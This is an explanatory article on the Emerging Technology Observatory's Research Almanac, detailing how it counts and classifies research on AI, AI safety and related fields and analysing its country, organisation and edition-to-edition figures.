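# The Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac: how it counts research on AI safety and other technologies, and what it reports

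## What the Research Almanac is and how its figures are made

The Research Almanac is a free online dashboard of trends in scientific publishing. It has a page for each of more than twenty research topics, including artificial intelligence (AI), AI safety, robotics and cybersecurity. Each page shows the number of English-language articles on the topic, the countries and organisations where their authors work, and how often other articles and patents cite them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public data platform launched in 2022, publishes the Almanac. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and CSET's data team maintains the dashboard. CSET describes its job as giving decision-makers data-driven analysis of what new technologies mean for security, and the Almanac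 serves the same audience.

Arnold, Melot and colleagues (2023) put the first version of the *ETO Research Almanac* online on 19 May 2023, with pages only on AI and its applications. ETO presented it as a quick overview for people who did not need the detail of its larger tools, such as the Map of Science, which sorts the world's research papers into clusters. The sample questions were ones a policy analyst might ask, such as how much AI research deals with safety, how much European authors contribute to robotics, and which companies publish the most highly cited safety papers. In its *Documentation* for the Almanac, ETO says the tool should not be used to settle which country or organisation is "ahead" in a technology. Published research is one sign of activity among many, and a country can publish a great deal while commercialising or deploying little.

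ETO added cybersecurity in November 2024, and language models and chip design in December. The largest expansion came in the summer of 2026, when ETO updated every page to data for 2019–2024 and added eleven topics, mostly applications of AI in biology, medicine and security. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which describes these changes, is undated. ETO's news feed of 16 July 2026 does not yet list it, and the home page of the *Research Almanac* gives 11 August 2026 as the date of the site's last update, so the new data went online between those dates, most likely on 11 August.

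Each release of the data, or edition, covers six publication years. ETO has written about three editions: 2017–2022, 2018–2023 and 2019–2024. These editions share most of their years, but ETO recalculates all the figures for each edition from a database that keeps changing, so the figure for 2020 can differ from one edition to the next.

### What a topic page shows

Each topic in the main menu has a single page of charts and tables, which covers total output and growth, then countries, research organisations, patents and industry, and the topic's ten most-cited articles. People quote the country table most. In the 2019–2024 edition of the AI page, ETO lists 77,219 articles for the United Kingdom, growth of 48%, a global share of 4% and an average of 34.2 citations per article. The tables for organisations and companies are simpler and show a count of articles, an average number of citations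 and a home country.

Some sections have a "top-cited" switch that limits the figures to the most-cited tenth of articles. With it on, the United Kingdom's count falls to 14,042 and its share doubles to 8%.

Outsiders cannot recompute the Almanac's figures because ETO's licences with commercial data providers forbid it to release the underlying records. To check a figure, they have to work from the published description of the method.

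### From a paper to a point on a chart

Suppose two researchers at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo write a paper on how robots grasp objects. They post it in December 2022 on arXiv, a free repository where scientists share papers, and a journal publishes it in 2023.

The paper first has to reach the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), the database behind every figure in the Almanac. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the MAC, it holds over 280 million articles, a word that here takes in peer-reviewed publications, working papers and preprints. The records come from five sources:

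- The Lens, a commercial database of scholarly works and patents
- arXiv
- Papers with Code, a site for machine-learning papers and the software that goes with them
- Semantic Scholar, a large open database of papers
- OpenAlex, another large open database

The database no longer includes a sixth source, Clarivate's Web of Science. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, reports that dropping it removed roughly 7% of the publications then in the database. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields. In the same overhaul, ETO replaced the data on authors' affiliations.

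The Almanac misses research that none of its sources carry. Military laboratories and companies do much research that they never publish, and ETO says it cannot know how much of this there is or how including it would change the figures. The gap is wider in some fields. ETO's *Key trends in global semiconductor research* singles out chips, where much of the work happens inside industry. Cybersecurity is another such field. Among the explanations that ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* offers for Google's absence from the cybersecurity rankings are that companies may withhold such work for security or competitive reasons, or publish it on their own websites, which the MAC does not track.

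The grasping paper probably enters the MAC more than once, as a preprint from arXiv, as a journal article from OpenAlex, and perhaps again from Semantic Scholar. Counting every copy would inflate the totals, so ETO merges duplicates automatically. Its program first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts so that small formatting differences don't matter. It then treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The program also merges records from the same year whose text is nearly identical. The merged record takes the earliest year from any source, so the grasping paper is counted in 2022 even though the journal printed it in 2023.

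This works less well if one source has only a title, or has the title in a different language, because the program then has less to match on and may treat the same article as two.

ETO then filters articles by language, keeping only those with an English title or abstract. The language of the body text does not matter, so the Almanac's "English-language research" can include an article written in Chinese with an English abstract.

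The larger distortion comes from records that are missing before the English-only filter is applied. Many Chinese journals are available only through databases in China, to which ETO and many other organisations outside the country have lost access. ETO says it restricts the Almanac to English because it has so few Chinese-language records as a result. Chinese totals are therefore too low as a measure of all Chinese research, and ETO asks readers to treat them with particular care. Readers cannot tell from the Almanac's data how large the shortfall is or whether it is proportionally the same in every topic.

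The next step is to assign the paper a topic. Libraries and journals label articles by discipline, such as biology or computer science, but these labels are a poor way to identify AI research because it appears in every discipline. ETO's *New features* argues that keyword searches, the obvious alternative, fail when they omit an important word or when researchers change their vocabulary.

ETO instead relies on how specialists have sorted papers on arXiv. Authors choose subject labels for the papers they post there, and arXiv's editors correct the labels where necessary. ETO used the titles and abstracts of this large set of papers to train a separate classifier for each of five labels: AI, computer vision (the analysis of images), natural language processing (the analysis of text and speech), robotics, and cybersecurity. A classifier is a statistical model that predicts from an article's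 text and other data whether the article belongs to a topic. ETO built these five from SPECTER, an existing language model for scientific papers. It then ran each classifier over the other articles in the MAC that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract. Finally, ETO adds the AI tag to any article tagged for vision, language or robotics that the AI classifier missed, so the AI page contains everything on those three pages. It does not do this for articles tagged only for cybersecurity.

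The grasping paper has arXiv's robotics label, so it appears on both the robotics and AI pages. If it had appeared only in the journal, its tags would have depended on the classifiers.

An advantage of this method is that nobody at ETO had to write a definition of AI, but it makes the Almanac depend on the habits of arXiv's users. Computer scientists and physicists use arXiv much more than clinicians do, so a classifier that learned from it may be less accurate on an article about reading X-rays in a hospital journal. Missing text adds to the uncertainty, because 51% of articles in the MAC have no abstract in any language and a classifier can use only their titles. ETO calls all the resulting totals estimates. It uses other methods for other topics: a purpose-built classifier for AI safety, a commercial language model for papers on language models and chips, and a comparison with Wikipedia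 articles for academic subjects.

### Which country gets the paper

ETO assigns a paper to countries based on the organisations its authors list on it, regardless of their nationality. If one of the Texas authors takes a job in Tokyo next year, the grasping paper still counts for the United States, and that author's next paper counts for Japan. To find the country, ETO matches each organisation's name to the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions, and uses its own model where the registry has no entry. Some territories and special administrative regions may appear separately from the state they belong to.

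ETO counts a paper as one full article for each country with at least one author on it. The grasping paper has two Texas authors and one Tokyo author, so it counts once for the United States and once for Japan. ETO counts organisations the same way, so Texas and Tokyo also get one article each. Some other studies of publishing divide the credit, which would give the United States two thirds of the paper and Japan one third.

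Country shares therefore need not add up to 100%. On a page that held only this paper, the United States and Japan would each have a share of 100%. A country whose researchers collaborate widely abroad gains from the rule compared with one whose researchers mostly work with each other.

Missing data, by contrast, lower a country's share. An article that names no organisation, or whose organisation ETO cannot place, still counts in the topic's total but goes to no country. If a topic had 1,000 articles, of which 200 had no known country and 240 had an American author, the Almanac's method would give the United States 24%, although its share of the articles with a known country would be 30%. ETO has no author data for 21% of the articles in the MAC, and no country for 28% of the distinct organisations. On the AI page for 2019–2024, the shares of the ten leading countries sum to only 69%, despite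 the double counting. Smaller producers and articles without a country account for the rest, in proportions that the table does not show. A country's share in the Almanac is therefore best read as a minimum. Comparing two countries is safer than relying on either figure alone, as long as the gaps affect both about equally.

### Growth, top-cited articles and patents

Growth is the percentage change in the number of articles per year between an edition's first year and its last. ETO's April 2025 analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, puts the growth of AI safety research between 2018 and 2023 at 312%. This means that for every 100 articles in 2018 there were 412 in 2023, which is compound growth of about 33% a year.

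Actual growth was uneven, and ETO noted an especially big jump in 2023. The growth figure depends only on the first and last years, and it can be negative. On its robotics page for 2019–2024, ETO lists France at −19% and Canada at −1%, meaning that researchers there published fewer robotics articles in 2024 than in 2019.

The count for the end year is also the least reliable, because databases take time to add new publications. ETO's cautious rule of thumb is that data for the most recent two years may be significantly incomplete. ETO published the 312% figure sixteen months after the end of 2023, and the 2019–2024 edition about nineteen months after the end of 2024, so the end year of each edition was still within that two-year period. Missing articles usually make growth look too low. If a tenth of the safety articles from 2023 had still been missing, and none from 2018, the true figure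 would have been about 358%.

A simple count gives an influential paper and an ignored one the same weight. The top-cited switch addresses this by limiting the count to the most cited 10% of a topic's articles from each publication year. ETO ranks each year separately because an article from 2019 has had five more years to collect citations than one from 2024, so a single ranking would consist mostly of old papers.

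On the AI page, switching to the top-cited table raises the combined share of the ten leading countries from 69% to 95%, although the ten countries are not quite the same. Highly cited papers may more often have authors in several countries, and so count several times, or their records may be more complete. Either would raise the shares for reasons unrelated to the quality of a country's work, so comparing countries within the top-cited table makes more sense than reading much into a single country's rise between the two tables.

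The patent figures show how many of a topic's articles have been cited in patents. The MAC contains no patents, but one of its five sources, The Lens, tracks which scholarly articles patents refer to, and ETO uses those references to produce the figures. At the launch, ETO phrased the question for computer vision as how many articles "eventually get cited in patents". The figures give some indication of whether research feeds into inventions, but they don't count inventions. If a company filed a thousand robotics patents that referred to no scholarly articles, the figures wouldn't change. Recent articles will also tend to score low, since an inventor has to find the paper, build on it and file a patent before it can be cited. The company ranking in the same part of the page counts published articles too, so a firm that patents a great deal and publishes little will rank low or not appear.

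## How the Almanac decides what counts as AI safety research

ETO used arXiv subject labels to build its robotics and vision classifiers, but arXiv has no label for AI safety, so ETO had to build that classifier differently. The field also has no journal of record. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), collecting safety papers to study for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety and had to gather papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

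ETO therefore wrote its own definition, with help from specialists on CSET's staff, and published it in June 2023. ETO defines AI safety research as research on making deployed AI systems work as intended with minimal adverse side effects. The definition focuses on the difference between how systems perform in development and how they perform in use. A system can score well on its developers' test data and still fail in use because it encounters different data or someone feeds it malicious inputs.

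### What is in and what is out

ETO counts research on robustness, or how systems cope with noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs, as AI safety research. It also includes research on explainability, undesired bias, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour match human values and intentions. Lastly, it includes work on testing systems where people use them, on training those users, and on systems that coordinate with humans.

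Bias is on this list because of how ETO interprets "intended function", even though a biased system can be doing exactly what its training data taught it. Developers seldom write down everything their system should not do, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. The designers of a credit-scoring program presumably don't want it to discriminate illegally by race. If it does, it has failed to perform its intended function, just as a self-driving car has failed when it kills someone.

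The definition also requires safety to be the article's main subject and the link to deployed systems to be direct. ETO gives the example of two articles on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. An article on how to make an AI system adhere to utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarianism to rival theories probably would not. The same requirements exclude purely normative ethics and general improvements in accuracy, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. They also exclude an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain governments, because the effect is too indirect.

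The Almanac also excludes research that uses AI to fight crime or detect intruders on a network, and most privacy-preserving machine learning. Research agendas and studies of the AI safety field itself don't count either, so ETO's own analyses of AI safety publishing would not qualify.

Some of these boundaries are awkward. ETO includes governance measures that affect how a system performs in use, but says it will usually exclude public policy research because that work tends to be about incentives for developers. The rule against counting research agendas is harder to defend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical agenda of five problems. ETO's rule would ordinarily exclude that paper, even though later papers that work on its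 problems would count.

ETO deliberately made the definition broad to cover many plausible ideas of what AI safety is. An earlier CSET study, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), had a narrower scope. It looked at robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and reward learning (inferring the goals that people want a system to pursue). The 2023 definition adds bias, human oversight and many other topics that other writers call "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI". Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field have criticized this widening of the term beyond existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), while others have praised it. ETO warns readers who care mainly about the long-term dangers of advanced AI that its figures may describe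 a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

### How the classifier works

ETO had to apply the definition to far more articles than its staff could read, so it trained a model to imitate their judgments. ETO first gathered articles that might concern AI safety. Some were general AI articles, and others came from conferences, workshops and online collections with a safety theme. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and marked each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 articles a second time using the same written definition, and their labels matched the originals for 75% of them.

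A few thousand labels are not many for training a classifier. ETO stretched them with a technique called weak supervision, in which simple rules stand in for human readers:

1. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones. It split the whole collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
2. Using the development set, it settled on 83 rules, each of which votes on whether an article is safety research. A rule might, for instance, vote yes if the abstract contains "adversarial examples". Of the 83, 69 look for keywords, patterns of text or ranges of publication years, and 14 depend on which group of similarly worded articles an article belongs to. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development set.
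3. The rules' votes were combined into a single provisional label for each article. The rules reached 99% of the development set, with about five votes per article on average, and contradicted each other on 10.5%.
4. ETO trained a logistic regression on these provisional labels. This is a simple statistical model that gives weights to an article's features and adds them up to estimate the probability that it is safety research.

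ETO then ran the finished classifier on the English-language articles in the MAC that already had the general AI tag, so it did not run on any safety articles that the AI classifier had missed. If, for example, the AI classifier caught 90% of all safety articles and the safety classifier caught 80% of those, 72% would reach the AI safety page.

The classifier uses publication years as a clue. If the rules treat a recent date as a sign of safety research, part of the growth in ETO's safety figures could come from the classifier itself.

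### What the scores mean

On the validation set, 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected were safety research according to ETO's staff (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall).

ETO combines precision and recall into an F1 score of 76.3%. F1 is their harmonic mean, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low, so a classifier cannot get a good score by selecting every article. ETO also reports a "macro-averaged" F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the first F1 and a second one calculated by treating the non-safety articles as the ones to find. The second F1 must therefore be about 88.7%.

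These scores may not hold for the whole database, because precision depends on how common true cases are. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 68% of true cases and wrongly selects 4% of the others. If half the items are true cases, 94% of its selections are correct. If only 5% are true cases, less than 48% of its selections are correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector's measured precision on three datasets. It averaged about 95% on two that consisted mostly or wholly of true cases, and was 18% on the third, where about a tenth were true cases.

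ETO's documentation does not give the share of safety research in the validation set, but readers can calculate it from the published scores. The calculation is not ETO's, and it assumes that all the scores come from the same hand-labelled articles and that the macro average weights the two classes equally.

Let p be the proportion of those articles that were safety research. The classifier found 0.798p and missed 0.202p. At 73.1% precision, it must also have wrongly selected 0.294p. F1 equals twice the number of correct articles in a class, divided by that same number plus all the mistakes, so for the non-safety class:

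(2 − 2.587p) ÷ (2 − 2.092p) = 0.887

This gives p ≈ 0.31. For every 1,000 hand-labelled validation articles, the result looks like this:

| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 246 | 62 | 308 |
| Other AI research | 91 | 601 | 692 |
| Total | 337 | 663 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation articles were safety research, then, and the classifier wrongly selected 91 of the 692 others, or about 13%.

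If two people each marked 31% of articles as safety research at random, they would agree on 57% of them. The human readers agreed on 75%, which is about two fifths of the way from 57% to perfect agreement, assuming the 256 articles had a similar share of safety research.

A 13% error rate cannot be right for AI research as a whole. ETO's *AI safety* page for 2019–2024 reports 11,829 articles from the United States, a 21% share, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in total. ETO's AI page reports 459,932 articles from China, a 25% share, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. The classifier therefore selects roughly 3% of AI articles, and ETO's own estimate from an earlier edition is about 2%. If the classifier wrongly selected 13% of non-safety articles, it would select about 240,000 articles even if no AI research concerned safety.

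The usual correction for such errors does not work here. Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a meaningless negative answer if the proportion testing positive is below the test's false positive rate. With ETO's figures, it estimates that safety research makes up about −15% of AI research.

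The real error rate must be lower, assuming that ETO uses the same classifier with the same cut-off as in validation. There is a likely reason. ETO chose many of the articles for labelling because they might concern safety, so the non-safety articles among them were probably harder to reject than an ordinary paper on, say, recognising crop diseases. But the published scores do not reveal how much lower the rate is, and small differences matter a great deal. If recall stays at 79.8% and the classifier selects 3% of AI articles, the possibilities include these:

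| Non-safety articles wrongly selected | Precision | True share of safety in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 68% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 34% | 1.3% |

Precision would remain at 73% only if the error rate were about 0.8%, a sixteenth of the rate in validation. That is possible, but the published scores don't show it. Wrongly selected articles can distort comparisons between countries as well as the totals. They come from AI research in general, so a high error rate would pull each country's share of safety research towards its share of AI research.

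### A count with a different definition

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a much narrower definition and a different sample. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers with longer instructions, and they dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a minor concern.

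Their safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this scope from the safety policies of leading AI companies. Research on social bias usually goes in the ethics class, and research on the robustness of narrower models goes in the reliability class.

By this definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics. The study's main finding is that only 11% of 2,182 safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their definition partly explains this gap, because it classes most research on bias as ethics. So they also checked the wording of the abstracts, however the papers were classified. Of 254 papers focused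 on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

Over the six years, safety made up 3.1% of their sample, almost the same as the 3% that the Almanac's figures imply. The match is a coincidence, because ETO uses a broader definition of safety but applies it to all AI research, including journals in applied fields where safety work may be rarer. Moving just the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination from ethics to safety, as ETO's definition would largely require, would raise the conference share from 3.1% to 5.7%.

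Comparing how two studies classified the same papers better isolates the effect of the definition. Roytburg and Miller had used keywords and a language model to sort papers from many of the same conferences, with a broad idea of safety closer to ETO's. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but in their own first-stage screening they classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Agreement was much higher on ethics, where 81% of papers kept the label.

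Silva and Oduro also checked their labels by having another model relabel a sample from each class, then weighting the results by the size of the class in the full collection. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases. A similar check would help with the Almanac. It is weaker evidence than a human check because two models can make the same mistake, but its results apply to the whole collection and not just a set rich in safety papers.

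### Checking ETO's labels

Outsiders can run a similar check on ETO's classifier using the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, a free dataset that ETO has published since April 2024. It adds ETO's topic tags to the records in OpenAlex, one of the MAC's sources. The tags come from the same classifiers as the Almanac's, and ETO updates them monthly. The safety tag is "true" or "false" for each work that ETO's models classify as AI research, and blank for everything else. CSET (2026) released version 5.17.0, a 2.8-gigabyte download, on 25 May 2026.

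A researcher could estimate precision by drawing 400 works at random from those tagged as safety, looking up their titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, and judging them by ETO's definition. If about 73% qualified, the margin of sampling error would be around four percentage points either way. Using several readers would be wise because CSET's own readers often disagreed.

Recall is harder to measure because missed safety articles are rare among the works without the safety tag. If the classifier's validation scores held throughout AI research, a random sample of 1,000 untagged AI works would contain only about six safety articles. A researcher would need to read many thousands of untagged works, or search first among those with safety-related words, which would make the sample no longer random.

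The Overlay cannot reproduce the Almanac's totals. It leaves out articles that reach the MAC only through other sources, and it does not include ETO's data on authors' organisations and countries.

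## What the AI safety page reports, and whether its editions can be compared

In the 2019–2024 edition of the AI safety page, ETO lists 11,829 articles with authors at American organisations and 6,772 with authors at Chinese ones. No other country reaches 3,000. The five largest producers are:

| Country | Articles | Share | Growth | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
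| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

India's growth looks so large because it published few safety articles in 2019. Growth of 1,481% means it published nearly 16 articles in 2024 for each one in 2019. Since its six-year total was 2,327, it can have published at most 138 in 2019.

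The United States has more top-cited safety articles than China because it publishes more safety articles overall. About 14% of each country's articles are in the most-cited tenth. American articles average more citations (48.1 against 35.5), partly because Chinese output has grown so fast that more of it is recent and has had less time to collect citations. The top-cited ranking largely avoids this problem because it compares articles from the same year.

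The estimate of about 56,000 safety articles, or roughly 3% of AI research, is consistent with the other figures on the page. The ten leading countries' counts and shares imply a total between about 55,000 and 57,500. The top-cited table, which should cover a tenth of all articles, also implies a total of about 56,000.

### Universities, companies and missing laboratories

Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any organisation (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Seven of the top ten organisations are American. Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon (126) and Google (119).

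Google also leads the companies, with 363 articles, followed by Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194) and Tencent (162). Google's articles average 199.5 citations and IBM's average 45, a wider gap than in their number of articles. The rest of the top ten are Alibaba, Meta, the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from this list, although both do well-known safety research. Baidu is tenth with 76 articles, so ETO must have found 76 or fewer for each of them.

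One reason is that these companies publish few papers. The report that Stein-Perlman presents in *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found only 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024, using a narrower definition than ETO's.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. But three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, after the Almanac's data end. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The study defines safety more narrowly than ETO does, so its percentages are not comparable with the Almanac's, but the steep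 rise suggests that the Almanac's 3%, an average over six years, is well below the current share.

A publication count also misses work that companies put only on their own websites. Even a count designed for those websites can be inaccurate. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* classified 86 posts from Anthropic's main research page and found that safety's share was falling. A reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site and gave fifteen examples. Other readers pointed out that the leading laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Counting a company's published work can therefore understate the amount of safety research it does but overstate safety's share of its research.

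Google's total may also be incomplete. ETO does not combine subsidiaries with their parent companies, so a paper whose authors list DeepMind as their employer may not count toward Google's total.

### Two neighbouring topics

The summer 2026 update added pages on two topics close to AI safety, and China leads on both. The *Adversarial machine learning* page presumably covers research on attacking and defending AI systems, much of which falls within ETO's definition of safety. It lists 8,984 articles from China (27%), 6,064 from the United States (18%) and 3,848 from India (12%). Chinese output grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore.

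China thus has more articles on adversarial machine learning than on all of AI safety, so at least 2,200 of them must be missing from the safety page. Either they don't meet ETO's definition or one of the two selection methods misclassifies them. ETO appears to choose articles for the newer page by comparing their text with Wikipedia entries, which could bring in papers on generative adversarial networks. These systems learn to produce realistic images by training two models against each other, and they usually have nothing to do with security. Nvidia did influential work on them, and its articles on this page average 238.9 citations, far more than those of any other company in the top ten. This is only a guess, but it might also help explain why American output appears to shrink, since interest in these networks peaked years ago.

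ETO's *AI + information privacy* page covers a much smaller literature, an estimated 7,600 articles. China has 1,781 (23%), the United States 1,255 (17%) and India 1,204 (16%). China also leads among top-cited articles, by 34% to 24%. The highest growth figure is Saudi Arabia's 4,000%, but it has only 255 articles over the whole period, so it can have published no more than six in 2019.

ETO leaves most privacy research out of its safety count. Adding it would narrow the American lead over China only a little. If the safety and privacy pages had no articles in common, the ratio of American to Chinese safety articles would fall from 1.7 to 1.5.

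### The earlier editions

ETO has analysed two earlier editions of the safety page, first in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from April 2024, and then in its April 2025 post:

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | 2% |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 |
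| Citations per AI article | 16 | 16 |
| US share (top-cited) | 40% (58%) | 30% (44%) |
| Chinese share (top-cited) | 12% (20%) | 12% (18%) |
| European share (top-cited) | 19% (15%) | 18% (17%) |

Some of these figures can be compared fairly easily with those in the current edition. The total keeps growing, and safety remains a small part of AI research. The apparent rise from 2% to 3% may be partly due to rounding, since the earlier figure could have been as high as 2.4%.

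The American share is much harder to explain. Across the three editions it fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%, while China's stayed at 12%. Among top-cited articles, it fell from 58% to 44% and then to 30%. A reader comparing the editions might conclude that the United States had lost half its standing in AI safety research in two years.

In 2025, ETO wrote that among top-cited articles, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans, and that the difference might not be meaningful because the numbers were fuzzy estimates. In its published figures, though, the American lead over Europe shrank much more, from 43 points to 27 among top-cited articles and from 21 to 12 among all articles. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with recalculated ones for 2017–2022. If so, most of the drop in the published figures came from the recalculation.

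### How much of the American decline is real

Some of the apparent fall in the American share is probably real. ETO applies the same methods to every year within an edition, and in the current edition the United States has the slowest growth of the ten leading countries. France, the next slowest, grew by 109%. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the American share of the ten countries' combined count fell from nearly half in 2019 to about 30% in 2024, when the United States published about 2,500 safety articles and China about 2,100.

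But growth elsewhere can't account for the falls between editions. The second edition covers 2018–2023 and the third covers 2019–2024. ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American count. Instead it fell from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829, so ETO must now be crediting the United States with fewer articles from the same years. Assuming steady growth again, the current data would give about 10,700 American articles for 2018–2023, a fifth fewer than in the previous edition. The same calculation for China gives about 5,000, down about 8% from 5,400. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the recalculation reduced the American lead as well as both countries' totals.

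The earlier fall in the American share, from 40% to 30%, looks just as odd. Replacing 2017 with 2023 added about 15,000 articles to the world total but only about 1,500 to the American total. If those changes reflected real publishing, the American share of articles published in 2023 would have had to drop to roughly 15%.

Google's figures on the AI page also suggest that the measurement changed. A search engine's excerpt of the 2017–2022 edition still shows 7,356 AI articles for Google, whereas ETO lists 4,575 in the 2019–2024 edition. Both editions cover 2019 through 2022. If Google had published evenly over 2017–2022, those four shared years would contain about 4,900 articles, which is more than the newer edition counts for all six of its years. The discrepancy would be larger if Google published more in the later years of the first period.

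Counts have also changed within an edition. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports nearly 20,000 AI articles from the Chinese Academy of Sciences for 2017–2022, but the search excerpt shows 16,681 for the same years.

Many of the articles that dropped out of the American count probably have no country listed. The safety articles of the ten leading countries add up to about 31,800. ETO counts some of these more than once, so at least 23,000 articles are not credited to any of the ten. Smaller producers are unlikely to have published that many, since it would take 25 more countries matching Japan, which ranks tenth with 931 articles. If 30% of all safety articles lacked a country, the American share of the rest would be 30%, the same as the previous edition's figure for all articles.

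Missing country data can also explain why China's share looks flat. The gaps would lower its share, which may have roughly cancelled out the increase from fast growth.

The best-documented possible cause of the latest fall is the October 2025 overhaul of the MAC. ETO had mostly relied on affiliations from its data providers, but in the overhaul it switched to its current matching system. ETO says the new system is more accurate and added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organisational ones. It also warned that correcting mistaken countries and organisations had lowered some publication counts.

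Adding affiliations should by itself raise country shares, but corrections could reduce the number of articles credited to the United States or Google. Dropping Web of Science could also have removed addresses for articles that remained in the database through other sources. ETO found that dropping it had no notable effect on aggregate figures, but the American count for AI safety fell between the editions before and after the overhaul. The overhaul came too late to explain the drop from 40% to 30%, which was already in the April 2025 post. ETO's log of major changes lists no change to affiliations between the two posts, so the cause of that drop is unclear.

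OpenAlex, one of the MAC's sources, may have added to the gaps. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) compared two versions of the database for more than 13 million journal articles, one from September 2025 and one from after a major release that November. The newer version listed institutions for 1.28 million fewer of them. Coverage of articles from 2023 fell from 95% to 84%. Coverage of articles from 2025 was much worse in both versions, and after the release it was 6.3% for those in Elsevier journals. Jahn suspected both technical faults at OpenAlex and publishers not sharing affiliation data.

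This is only a possible cause. Jahn studied journals, whereas much AI safety research appears at conferences or as preprints. The MAC also has other sources for affiliations. OpenAlex has since restored institution data for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). ETO does not say whether the data behind its August 2026 update predates that repair.

Safety's share of each country's own AI research is a better basis for comparing editions, because an article with no recorded country is left out of both the safety count and the AI count. Semafor reported in April 2024 that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. In the current counts, the shares are 4.5% and 1.5%, close to the old figures despite the large fall in the American share of the world total. The United States still devotes a larger share of its published AI research to safety than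 China does, now about three times as large.

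## What the pages on AI overall, language models and other technologies report

China leads in AI research as a whole, although the United States leads in AI safety. In the 2019–2024 edition, ETO lists 459,932 AI articles from China, 261,681 from the United States and 186,797 from India. China's share is even larger on the computer vision page, where India ranks second. Japan ranks third on the robotics page.

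| Topic and country | Share of articles | Growth | Citations per article | Share of top-cited | Part of country's articles that are top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: China | 25% | 119% | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| AI: United States | 14% | 35% | 33.9 | 24% | 16% |
| AI: India | 10% | 212% | 11.4 | 6% | 6% |
| Vision: China | 35% | 101% | 25.2 | 44% | 13% |
| Vision: India | 13% | 164% | 11.2 | 6% | 5% |
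| Vision: United States | 11% | 25% | 45.6 | 20% | 18% |
| Robotics: China | 26% | 86% | 14.7 | 34% | 13% |
| Robotics: United States | 15% | 14% | 21.4 | 25% | 16% |
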